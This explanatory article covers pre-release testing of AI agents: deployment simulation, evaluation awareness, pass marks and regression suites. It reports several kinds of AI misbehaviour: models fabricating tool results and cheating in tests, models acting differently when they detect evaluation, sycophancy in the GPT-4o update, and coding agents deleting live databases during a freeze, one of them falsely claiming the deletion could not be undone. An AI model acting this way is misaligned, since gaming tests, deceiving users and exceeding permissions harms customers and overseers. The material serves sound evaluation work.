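Williams and colleagues start from real ChatGPT conversations with a model already in use. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the model awaiting release write the next reply. Because the messages are a fair sample of what people ask, the share of replies with a particular fault is a direct estimate of how common that fault will be after release.

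A language model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine are mostly about honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. A separate automated search looks for faults that nobody has listed yet. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates of misbehaviour before and after release.

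The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out Enterprise accounts, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, before they looked at how it had behaved in use, but they had improved the method and revised the numbers after its release. Their forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

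### Where the forecasts were right and wrong

When the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Those prompts cover only some kinds of harmful content. For the 13 large changes that both methods covered, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

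The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and it favours deployment simulation in two ways. First, three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model gave a bad answer and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Second, it includes only large changes, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. Across all 27 comparable cases, including the small changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

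The method also predicts the rates themselves. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a fault that really occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies might have a forecast of 15 or of about 7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and some much worse:

| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
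| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best forecast was the one for tool results. A developer who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed a threefold increase in a fault that matters a lot for agents.

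The method did worst at predicting calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

On average, deployment simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse under the scoring rule the researchers had chosen beforehand. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It makes sense to investigate a large predicted change but to be sceptical of the exact figure.

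Deployment simulation predicted rates better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. But the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, had no statistically significant advantage.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages came from the right period and the right model, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay itself. This difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, although this figure is calculated from old data and is not the result of a new forecast. The researchers suspect that the main problem was running the model through different software from that used to serve users, and they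 have since fixed this.

The search for unlisted faults also had one success. A replay would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model was released. It was the only significant new fault in the ChatGPT data and was fairly common, so the study provides little evidence of how well the search finds rarer faults.

### Why very rare failures stay invisible

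Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of 10 million. A service with 50 million conversations a day would have about five of these failures every day. But a test of one million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of including even one, so its results would usually look the same as those for a model that never fails. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 30 million conversations. Even one example may not be enough, since the researchers assumed that their search would reliably notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

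Testers are more likely to catch failures if they replay a larger share of risky conversations, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The shop might replay every email about an expensive order and one in 20 of the others, then count each replayed email from the second group 20 times. This works only if the shop knows which emails are risky. Replaying old emails also can't find failures that depend on something new, such as a tool that the old version didn't have, because nothing in those emails would lead the agent to use it. Testers still need edge-case and adversarial tests because these create the dangerous conditions directly.

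### From single replies to agent runs

These forecasts all concern a single reply in a chat. An agent's session is harder to replay because each step depends on what its tools return, and the systems behind those tools have changed since the original session. To replay last month's emails, the shop would have to restore each order record to its state when the email arrived. Giving an unreleased agent the live tools would avoid that work, but the agent could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

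Williams and colleagues tried to solve this for coding agents. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had the unreleased GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each, which could include many tool calls. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated endings in random order and asked which was real.

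With no extra help for the tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four things:

- the record of the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

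With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a judge that couldn't tell the difference. But the judge also ran on GPT-5.4, so a newer model might still be able to tell.

Realistic tools are necessary for a good forecast but don't guarantee one. The best evidence of accuracy is that when GPT-5.4 replayed sessions from its own period of use, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they do not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The record of the original session also becomes less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, which is more likely in longer runs. There is therefore much less evidence of accuracy for long agent runs than for chat.

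### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could undermine any forecast based on test results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in live use.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and label each one as a test or as real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

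A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. In tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it reasoned explicitly about being in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in production. The researchers found no such reasoning in tests of ordinary ability, which are closer to most of the refund agent's normal scenarios.

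Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that each generation of models is better at spotting signs of a test, such as inconsistent tool results, made-up data and obstacles that look deliberate. A model may therefore recognise a test environment that its predecessor took to be real. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's system card also shows more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The reassuring 5.1% for replayed conversations comes from a much older model, so developers should measure the rate again for each new model.

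Some precautions make it easier for an agent to recognise a test. An email address ending in ".test" is safe, but it also reveals that the customer is invented. The shop could instead use addresses at an ordinary-looking domain that it owns, as long as its test mailbox delivers nothing. It should also avoid unrealistically tidy data, such as a database in which every order costs a round number of dollars.

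### Whether awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being watched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an independent researcher put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an extra line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

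This evidence comes from a few days' work on one environment, and the write-up calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a weak grader, even though it rarely cheated in environments built as traps. A low cheating rate in obvious traps may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Experiments on models' internal workings also suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when researchers suppressed one internal signal linked to recognising tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. In these cases, an ordinary test would have made the model look safer than it was.

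The most relevant study for agents, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in a safety test and in similar real situations from anonymised Codex sessions. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. The refund agent could make the same mistake if a staff note on an order said "do not refund, bank dispute open".

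These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the failure, because harder cases might also be more confusing. So Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose of the test moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The result for Fable 5.2 may fit this pattern, since the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models is a small sample.

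Models can also behave worse because they expect to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks. The model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Nobody would release a model trained this way, so the experiment shows only that the effect is possible.

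One explanation for all these results is that models do what they think the tester wants. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that strengthened internal features of a small model, GPT-OSS-20b. Features linked to flattery raised the model's awareness of tests about as much as features linked to scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Models may therefore sometimes misbehave in tests because researchers seem to want them to.

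*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons why a model might react to signs of a test. The model may just be fragile and handle unfamiliar formats badly, or it may be changing its behaviour to serve different goals in different settings. A more realistic test should help a lot with fragility, but less with a strategic model, which would look for whatever clues remained.

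System cards don't yet establish how well test results predict behaviour after release. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was assessing mentioned being tested so often.

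No standard correction can convert an agent's test score into its score in live use, so testers have to measure how information about the test affects each agent's results. They could run the same cases in three versions: one that doesn't mention a test, one that says it is a test, and one that also states the test's purpose. If the pass rates differ by more than chance would explain, the agent's results depend on what it is told about the test.

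The shop should also check directly whether the model recognises tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes counting how often a model mentions being tested, and asking it after a run whether the run was a test. The shop should ask the same question about live transcripts, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test. A low count of spontaneous mentions is only weak evidence that the model doesn't recognise tests. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

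### Different users

Even an agent that never notices a test can do worse in live use because its real users differ from those in the test. To measure how much such a mismatch affects forecasts, Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

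Recent data seems to matter even while the same model is in use. For many faults, the rate varied more during one model's use than between models. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions rather than from users. The shop should still prefer last month's emails to last year's for a forecast, and add older ones for seasonal peaks.

To check for a change in users, the shop can sort a random sample of live emails into the types it used in testing and reweight its test results to match the live mix. Suppose the tests predicted a 94.7% success rate, staff who review live cases find 89%, and the reweighted results predict 92%. The change in mix then explains 2.7 points of the gap, and the shop has to find the cause of the other three.

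### Changed or unrealistic tools

Test results can also be less predictive when agents use simulated tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tested customer-service agents in simulated conversations before they served real customers. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, and the screening caught failed tool calls and a badly configured server. But the tests used stand-ins for any tools that could make changes, so they could not reveal delays, faults in the systems behind those tools or the effects of real changes to records.

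To find errors the way OpenAI does, the shop can take a sample of live emails, restore the order records and have the production version answer the emails again in the test environment. If that version passes 92% there but only 89% in live use, the environment is probably too easy. If it passes 89% in both, the environment is reproducing the live failures and the original test cases were too easy.

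The shop can also compare the tools directly by sending the same harmless requests, such as looking up an order, to the live system and its replica every night and flagging any difference in format, error messages or response time. This would catch a change, such as the refund tool switching from dollars to cents, before it invalidated the replica's results.

### Longer sessions

Tests tend to be short because long ones are expensive, and a simulated customer usually ends the conversation once it has an answer. Real customers may write back for weeks. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and built tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, and it recommends matching tests to real runs in length as well as content.

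The shop can compare the number of messages and tool calls per session in its tests with the number in live use, and should then split the live failure rate by session length. If sessions with more than ten messages fail three times as often and the tests contain none, the tests cover only the easy part of the job. Some sessions may also be long because the request was difficult, so the shop should add messages to some of its existing cases and see whether the same request fails more often.

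### Tests that leaked into training

A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. OpenAI calls this contamination, and also uses the term when the training data contains close variants of the tasks or when the model can find answers during the test, for example by browsing. In an extreme case, OpenAI's agents searched for answers on Hugging Face.

Public benchmarks are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. The shop's own cases are private, so its model probably wasn't trained on them. But if the developers rewrite the agent's instructions after every failed case, the instructions may end up fitting those cases rather than refund emails in general.

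The shop can check for both problems by writing new cases of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the agent's pass rates on the old and new sets. If the agent passes 95% of 300 old cases and 88% of 300 new ones, the seven-point drop is larger than the margin of error of about 4.4 points, assuming the cases are independent. The new cases might be harder by accident, so the shop should also run both sets on an older version of the agent, from before the developers saw the old cases. If that version does equally well on both, the newer version's drop is probably due to overfitting. The shop can then keep part of the new set away from its developers and use it only for release decisions.

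## How test results should decide a release

Test results predict live behaviour only roughly, but someone still has to use them to decide whether the agent can start work. The shop should set its pass marks before it sees the results, because a team that knows its agent scored 93% can easily find reasons why 93% is enough.

### Setting the pass marks

The tester lists the ways the agent can fail and ranks them by how much harm each would do and whether the shop could undo it. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office software, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos also asked whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

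Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible. That is true when the account's owner asked for the reset, but if an impostor asked, nobody can undo what the impostor reads. A tester should therefore rank each action by the worst mistake it plausibly allows.

Next, the shop gives each failure a tolerated rate. If the harm is financial, this is simple arithmetic. With N emails a week, an average cost of c per failure and an acceptable weekly loss of L,

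tolerated rate = L / (N × c)

If the shop gets 2,000 emails a week, loses $40 on a typical wrong payment and can accept losing $400 a week, it can tolerate ten wrong payments a week, or 0.5% of emails.

| Failure | Harm | Can the shop undo it? | Tolerated rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any wrong result, including a wrong answer | Usually low | Usually, with a second email | 5% |
| Wrong amount or second refund, up to $100 | Moderate | Only if the customer repays it | 0.5% |
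| Refund above $100 without approval | High | Only if the customer repays it | None |
| One customer's details sent to another | High | No | None |

No test can show that a failure never happens. Even showing that the agent leaks a customer's details at most once a year, or once in 104,000 emails, would take about 312,000 test cases without a leak, by the rule of three. For the last two failures, the shop needs limits in software. The refund tool must reject unapproved payments above $100, and the order tool must return only orders registered to the address that sent the email. IMDA also prefers fixed limits like these to written instructions, which an agent may ignore.

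For the other failures, the shop should compare the tolerated rate with the upper confidence bound. Suppose the agent makes three wrong payments in 1,000 cases. The observed rate is 0.3%, which is below the 0.5% mark, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.8%. To get the bound down to 0.5%, the shop needs more cases for each failure it allows:

| Wrong payments allowed | Cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 |
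| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1,550 |

The shop has to choose a row before testing. In every row, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing, but larger tests are less likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass the 600-case test only 55% of the time, and the 1,550-case test 93% of the time.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, recommends three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third is for results that are compatible with both a good agent and a bad one, and it stops a team from treating a lack of evidence as a pass. After an inconclusive result, the team can run more trials, but it shouldn't repeat the test until the agent passes, because an agent with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A sequential test checks the evidence as it accumulates, under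 rules that account for the repeated checks. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it cut the number of trials by 78%.

### A release sheet for the refund agent

A release sheet puts the pass marks, the results and the decision in one place. This one is for version 14 of the refund agent, which runs on a new model and has the two software limits described above. The people and numbers are invented.

| Test | Result | 95% upper bound | Pass mark | Verdict |
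| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Normal:** any wrong result | 51 of 1,600 | 4.0% | 5% | Pass |
| **Normal:** wrong amount or second refund | 2 of 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.5% | Pass |
| **Edge case:** failure after the refund call times out | 4 of 300 | 3.0% | 5% | Pass |
| **Edge case:** wrong decision on an item delivered 29–31 days ago | 9 of 200 | 7.7% | 5% | Inconclusive |
| **Adversarial:** undeserved refunds in a fixed set of 400 attacks | 2 | None | At most 5, as in version 13 | Pass |
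| **Adversarial:** two outside testers, five days, with the agent's instructions | 4 undeserved refunds, the largest $85 | None | No loss above $100 per order | Pass |
| **Veto:** unapproved refund above $100, refund to a different card, or one customer's details sent to another | None in any trial | None | None | Pass |

| Decision | |
| --- | --- |
| Version tested | Exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and approval rules |
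| Testers' doubts | Two support staff thought some refusals read like promises. Five colleagues read 60 refusals and disagreed. |
| Decides | Helen Marsh, head of customer service |
| Can stop the release | Daniel Okoro, security |
| Supplies the results, with no vote | Ruth Lind, the agent's developer |
| Way back | Version 13 stays ready, and Marsh or Okoro can restore it |
| Decision | Release, but staff answer emails about items delivered 29–31 days ago |

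One veto action in any trial blocks the release, regardless of the other results. The results sheet gives no upper bound for adversarial scenarios because attacks are not a random sample. Instead, it records who searched for attacks and what they found.

The agent made the wrong decision in 4.5% of the cases near the 30-day limit. That is below the threshold, but the upper bound on the error rate is well above it. Marsh doesn't have to delay the whole release for this. The shop's software can check the delivery date and send emails about these cases to staff while Lind runs more cases.

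The edge-case marks look lenient because they apply only when the condition occurs. If 1% of the shop's emails involve a timeout, a 5% failure rate on those emails means one failure a week.

Each measure needs its own pass mark. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant that had to pass on each of five measures before release. In 38 test runs, the rules rejected two builds. Both had a task success rate of 100%, but they cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Rules based only on task success and speed would have let both through.

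Maiorano's pass marks are a weaker model to follow. The pass mark was 80%, though the assistant normally succeeded at 92–95% of its tasks. A mark set below the system's usual success rate will catch a badly broken version, but it isn't evidence that users can tolerate a 20% failure rate.

### What official guidance asks for

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* the same month, written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Both documents are voluntary, but Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

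| Topic | Singapore | Six cyber agencies | Release sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking actions | By factors that include tolerance for error, access to sensitive data and reversibility | By impact, likelihood and reversibility | Decides the pass marks |
| Ordinary work | Task completion, policy compliance and tool calls, tested repeatedly | Sandbox tests before production, at several levels of autonomy | Two normal lines |
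| Edge cases | Response to errors and edge cases | Edge cases beyond typical conditions | Two edge-case lines |
| Attacks | Regular red teaming | Red teaming before release and during use | Two adversarial lines |
| Numerical pass marks | None | None | On most lines |
| Responsibility | Divided among leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Clearly assigned for errors | Named people |
| Outside review | An example, but no general requirement | Regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges | Outside testers |
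| Undoing a release | Procedures for taking agents offline | Versioning and rollback | Version 13 stays ready |

The sheet covers most of what the two documents call for in testing. It leaves out some other matters they cover, such as giving each agent its own identity, training the people who oversee the agent and monitoring it after release.

Neither document sets a pass mark, so a company could follow both and still release an agent that often fails. The omission is understandable in guidance for many kinds of organisation, but it leaves the hardest decision to each company. IMDA asks organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

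The documents differ most on which tasks agents should do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop's agent probably shouldn't issue refunds, because it moves money and reads personal data. The shop could argue that refunds capped at $100 are low-risk, but a customer's address and purchases are harder to call non-sensitive. A cautious shop would start with an agent that only drafts replies for staff to send.

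### When to test again

A release decision, like a test result, applies only to the version tested. Ge and colleagues count permissions and approval policies as part of that version, so a change to either should trigger a new test, just as a new model, prompt or tool does. A change in who uses the agent should also trigger a new test.

| What changed | Example | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
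| Model | The provider retires the old version | The whole sheet |
| Prompt | A developer shortens the instructions | The regression tests, then any line the edit could affect |
| Tool | The refund tool starts counting in cents | Every case that uses the tool, including timeouts |
| Permission | The agent may refund up to $200 without approval | The whole sheet, with new tolerated rates |
| User group | The shop starts selling in Spain | New normal and edge-case sets, plus attacks in Spanish |

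IMDA also lists signs of worse performance and new legal requirements as triggers. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as prompt refinements, and a full review for material changes, such as a new model. The lighter review saves effort, but even a small prompt edit can have serious effects.

In an invented example from an Anthropic training page, an insurer's coding agent has a rule against writing full responses to the logs. A developer deletes the rule because another safeguard already keeps fields marked as personal data out of the logs. But one unmarked field contains free text, and the agent logs a customer's name and phone number. An automated test catches this before the deletion takes effect.

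Sometimes the agent's behavior changes even though the shop has changed nothing. Bhardwaj describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider has silently updated the model. The shop should use a fixed model version if its provider offers one, and run some tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

### Regression suites

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen suite of regression tests that covers the core work and past failures. Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a test for it.

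The test for an incident should stay in the suite permanently, because the failure has already happened in real use and a later change can undo the fix without anyone noticing. For example, if the shop fixed a double refund by adding a sentence to the prompt, somebody may delete that sentence a year later because it looks unnecessary. A test that has passed all year can still catch this.

Tests that always pass can't show whether the agent is improving, so the shop also needs harder ones. Anthropic describes a product team that keeps two test suites for this reason, one to measure quality and one to catch regressions.

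The overall pass rate can hide a regression. If a new version fixes ten cases and breaks ten others, the rate stays the same. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore compares versions case by case to find cases that used to pass and now fail. Some of these failures are due to chance. If an agent passes each of 50 tests 99% of the time, at least one test will fail in about 40% of runs of the suite. The team should therefore rerun a failed case several times before attributing the failure to the new version. If the failure is a veto action, the team should always investigate it.

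### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

An agent can pass every check on a release sheet and still have a fault that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had this problem with an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The model was chatting with users rather than working as an agent, but the release decision was much the same.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made its model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

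When good test scores conflicted with a few people's impressions, OpenAI went with the scores, which it later called the wrong decision. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this update, and it also looks at these ratings when it tests a new version on users. People often like agreeable answers, so a more sycophantic model could do well in both training and the test.

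The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. A team that tests each change on its own should also test the final combination.

OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is people's impressions and the scores look good.
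- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Even minor updates come with an explanation of their known limitations.

In hindsight, the testers' doubts look more decisive than they were. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. A reasonable compromise is to let any tester's doubt hold a release until someone has investigated it or the person in charge has explained in writing why the release should go ahead, which is why the release sheet has a line for doubts.

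### Objections to pass marks

**Developers will tune the agent to the test.** A fixed pass mark rewards a higher score, whether or not the agent has improved. Teams usually guard against this by holding some cases back from the developers. *AgentDevel* also keeps its held-back set out of every release decision and uses it only once, when development is complete. A team that keeps updating its agent never reaches that point, so it should replace some of the held-back cases after each release. The agent must not see the checks either. In the insurer example, Anthropic deletes them from the agent's copy of the files before each run.

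Adding new cases also helps, but it doesn't prove that tuning hasn't happened. Maiorano enlarged the marketing assistant's test from 59 cases to 133 and found that task success fell slightly. He treats this as evidence against overfitting, because cases written to be easy would have kept the rate steady or raised it. But an assistant tuned to the old cases would also do worse on harder new ones.

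**The refund agent's release tests should be affordable.** The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's study cost $227, or about three cents each, and the refund agent's short runs should cost close to that. Even at 20 cents each, the 2,500 automated trials on the release sheet would cost $500. Complex agents would cost much more to test, at $5 to $15 per run. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, so one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

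A typical run of Maiorano's test took about seven minutes, and each extra case added roughly six seconds, so the shop can run its regression suite after every edit and save the full sheet for bigger changes. The human work is harder to speed up because people must write the cases, read trajectories and attack the agent.

**The people who build the agent grade their own work.** They want to release it, and they tend to test what they thought of while building it. The shop separates the roles by having Lind supply the results and Marsh decide whether to release the agent. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore does something similar with an agent that drafts reports. One team builds it, a separate risk team advises on controls, and the project owner remains accountable for its responsible use.

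Outside testers are more independent. In another of IMDA's examples, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an agent at a property company would reveal information to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts across four business areas. They asked indirect questions about areas that an account couldn't access, then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. They also showed the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

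Outside testers have weaknesses too. The company usually pays them, they know less about its work, and they can make mistakes, as Irregular did when it left its test environments connected to the internet. A small shop's best independent testers may be its own support staff, who know what customers really write and will have to answer the complaints if the agent is bad.

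## When testing in production is a warning sign

"Testing in production" can mean two different things. A team may use customers in place of a test programme, connecting a new agent to them with little or no testing and fixing whatever goes wrong. Or it may finish its tests first, then release the agent to a few customers to find what the tests missed, while watching it closely and keeping a quick way to stop it.

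Whether testing in production is a warning sign depends on what the team knew about the agent before customers used it, and on how much damage the agent could do before someone stopped it. Acceptable and worrying cases can look the same from outside, because in both the agent is live and engineers are reading its logs.

### The case against using customers as the first test

The shop can restore its test database after every trial, but it can't take back an email that gave a customer's home address to a violent former partner. If the team releases its agent without testing it, they won't find out that it can send such an email until it has sent one.

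The people affected haven't agreed to take part, either. Someone who writes in about a broken kettle probably doesn't know that the agent has never handled a real request. The victim may not even be using the agent. In the address example, the victim's former partner wrote to the shop.

Attackers can also reach a live agent from the first hour, whereas in a controlled environment the shop decides when the red team starts. Unlike a red teamer, a fraudster who finds a wording that gets an undeserved refund won't tell the shop.

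When a team tests an agent in production, it finds rare failures after they have hurt people. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one session out of 1,000, and the service handles 10,000 sessions a day, the failure affects about ten people a day, or about 30 in total if the team takes three days to notice. Three days isn't especially slow, because many of these failures produce no error message, and a customer may never find out that the agent sent their address to a stranger.

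By the rule of three, about 3,000 representative test cases would have had a 95% chance of showing the same failure at least once, without harming anyone. At 20 cents a trial, they would cost $600. If each live failure were a wrong payment of $40, the 30 failures would cost $1,200. The purely financial case for testing first therefore isn't overwhelming, but the case is much stronger when failures cause harm that money can't repair.

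These objections matter little for an agent that suggests titles for the staff's own meeting notes. Its mistakes are harmless, its users are colleagues who can agree to try it, and outsiders can't reach it, so a team can reasonably learn how it behaves by using it.

### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the database held executives' contact details, and Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days before declaring the freeze.

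The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

The simplest useful test would have been to declare a freeze and then try to delete a dummy table with the agent's access. The deletion would almost certainly have worked, since the real one did, and shown that the freeze was only an instruction.

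A test of the agent's behaviour would have been less certain to catch the problem. A tester could declare a freeze and then introduce a fault that the agent might try to fix by changing the data. But an agent that respects a freeze in a ten-minute test may lose track of it after days of work. If the agent broke the freeze in one trial out of 50, the tester would need about 150 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

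The PocketOS deletion, on 24 April 2026, began in staging. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it broad permissions at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

Some car-rental companies using PocketOS couldn't find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. According to Techzine, the latest restore point was months old and recent data could not be fully recovered, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

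Two checks that did not involve the agent would very probably have exposed the danger. A tester could have used each token available in staging to try to delete a dummy production volume. The tester could also have deleted a copy of the live volume and tried to restore it, which would have shown that the backups disappeared along with the data.

An edge-case test might also have helped, but accounts of the agent's task differ. Most describe an agent that ran into a credential mismatch during routine work. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that it misread a command to "clean up unused resources". To cover both accounts, a tester would have needed one case with a rejected credential and another with a vague request to tidy up. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation of its behaviour may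 not describe the real cause.

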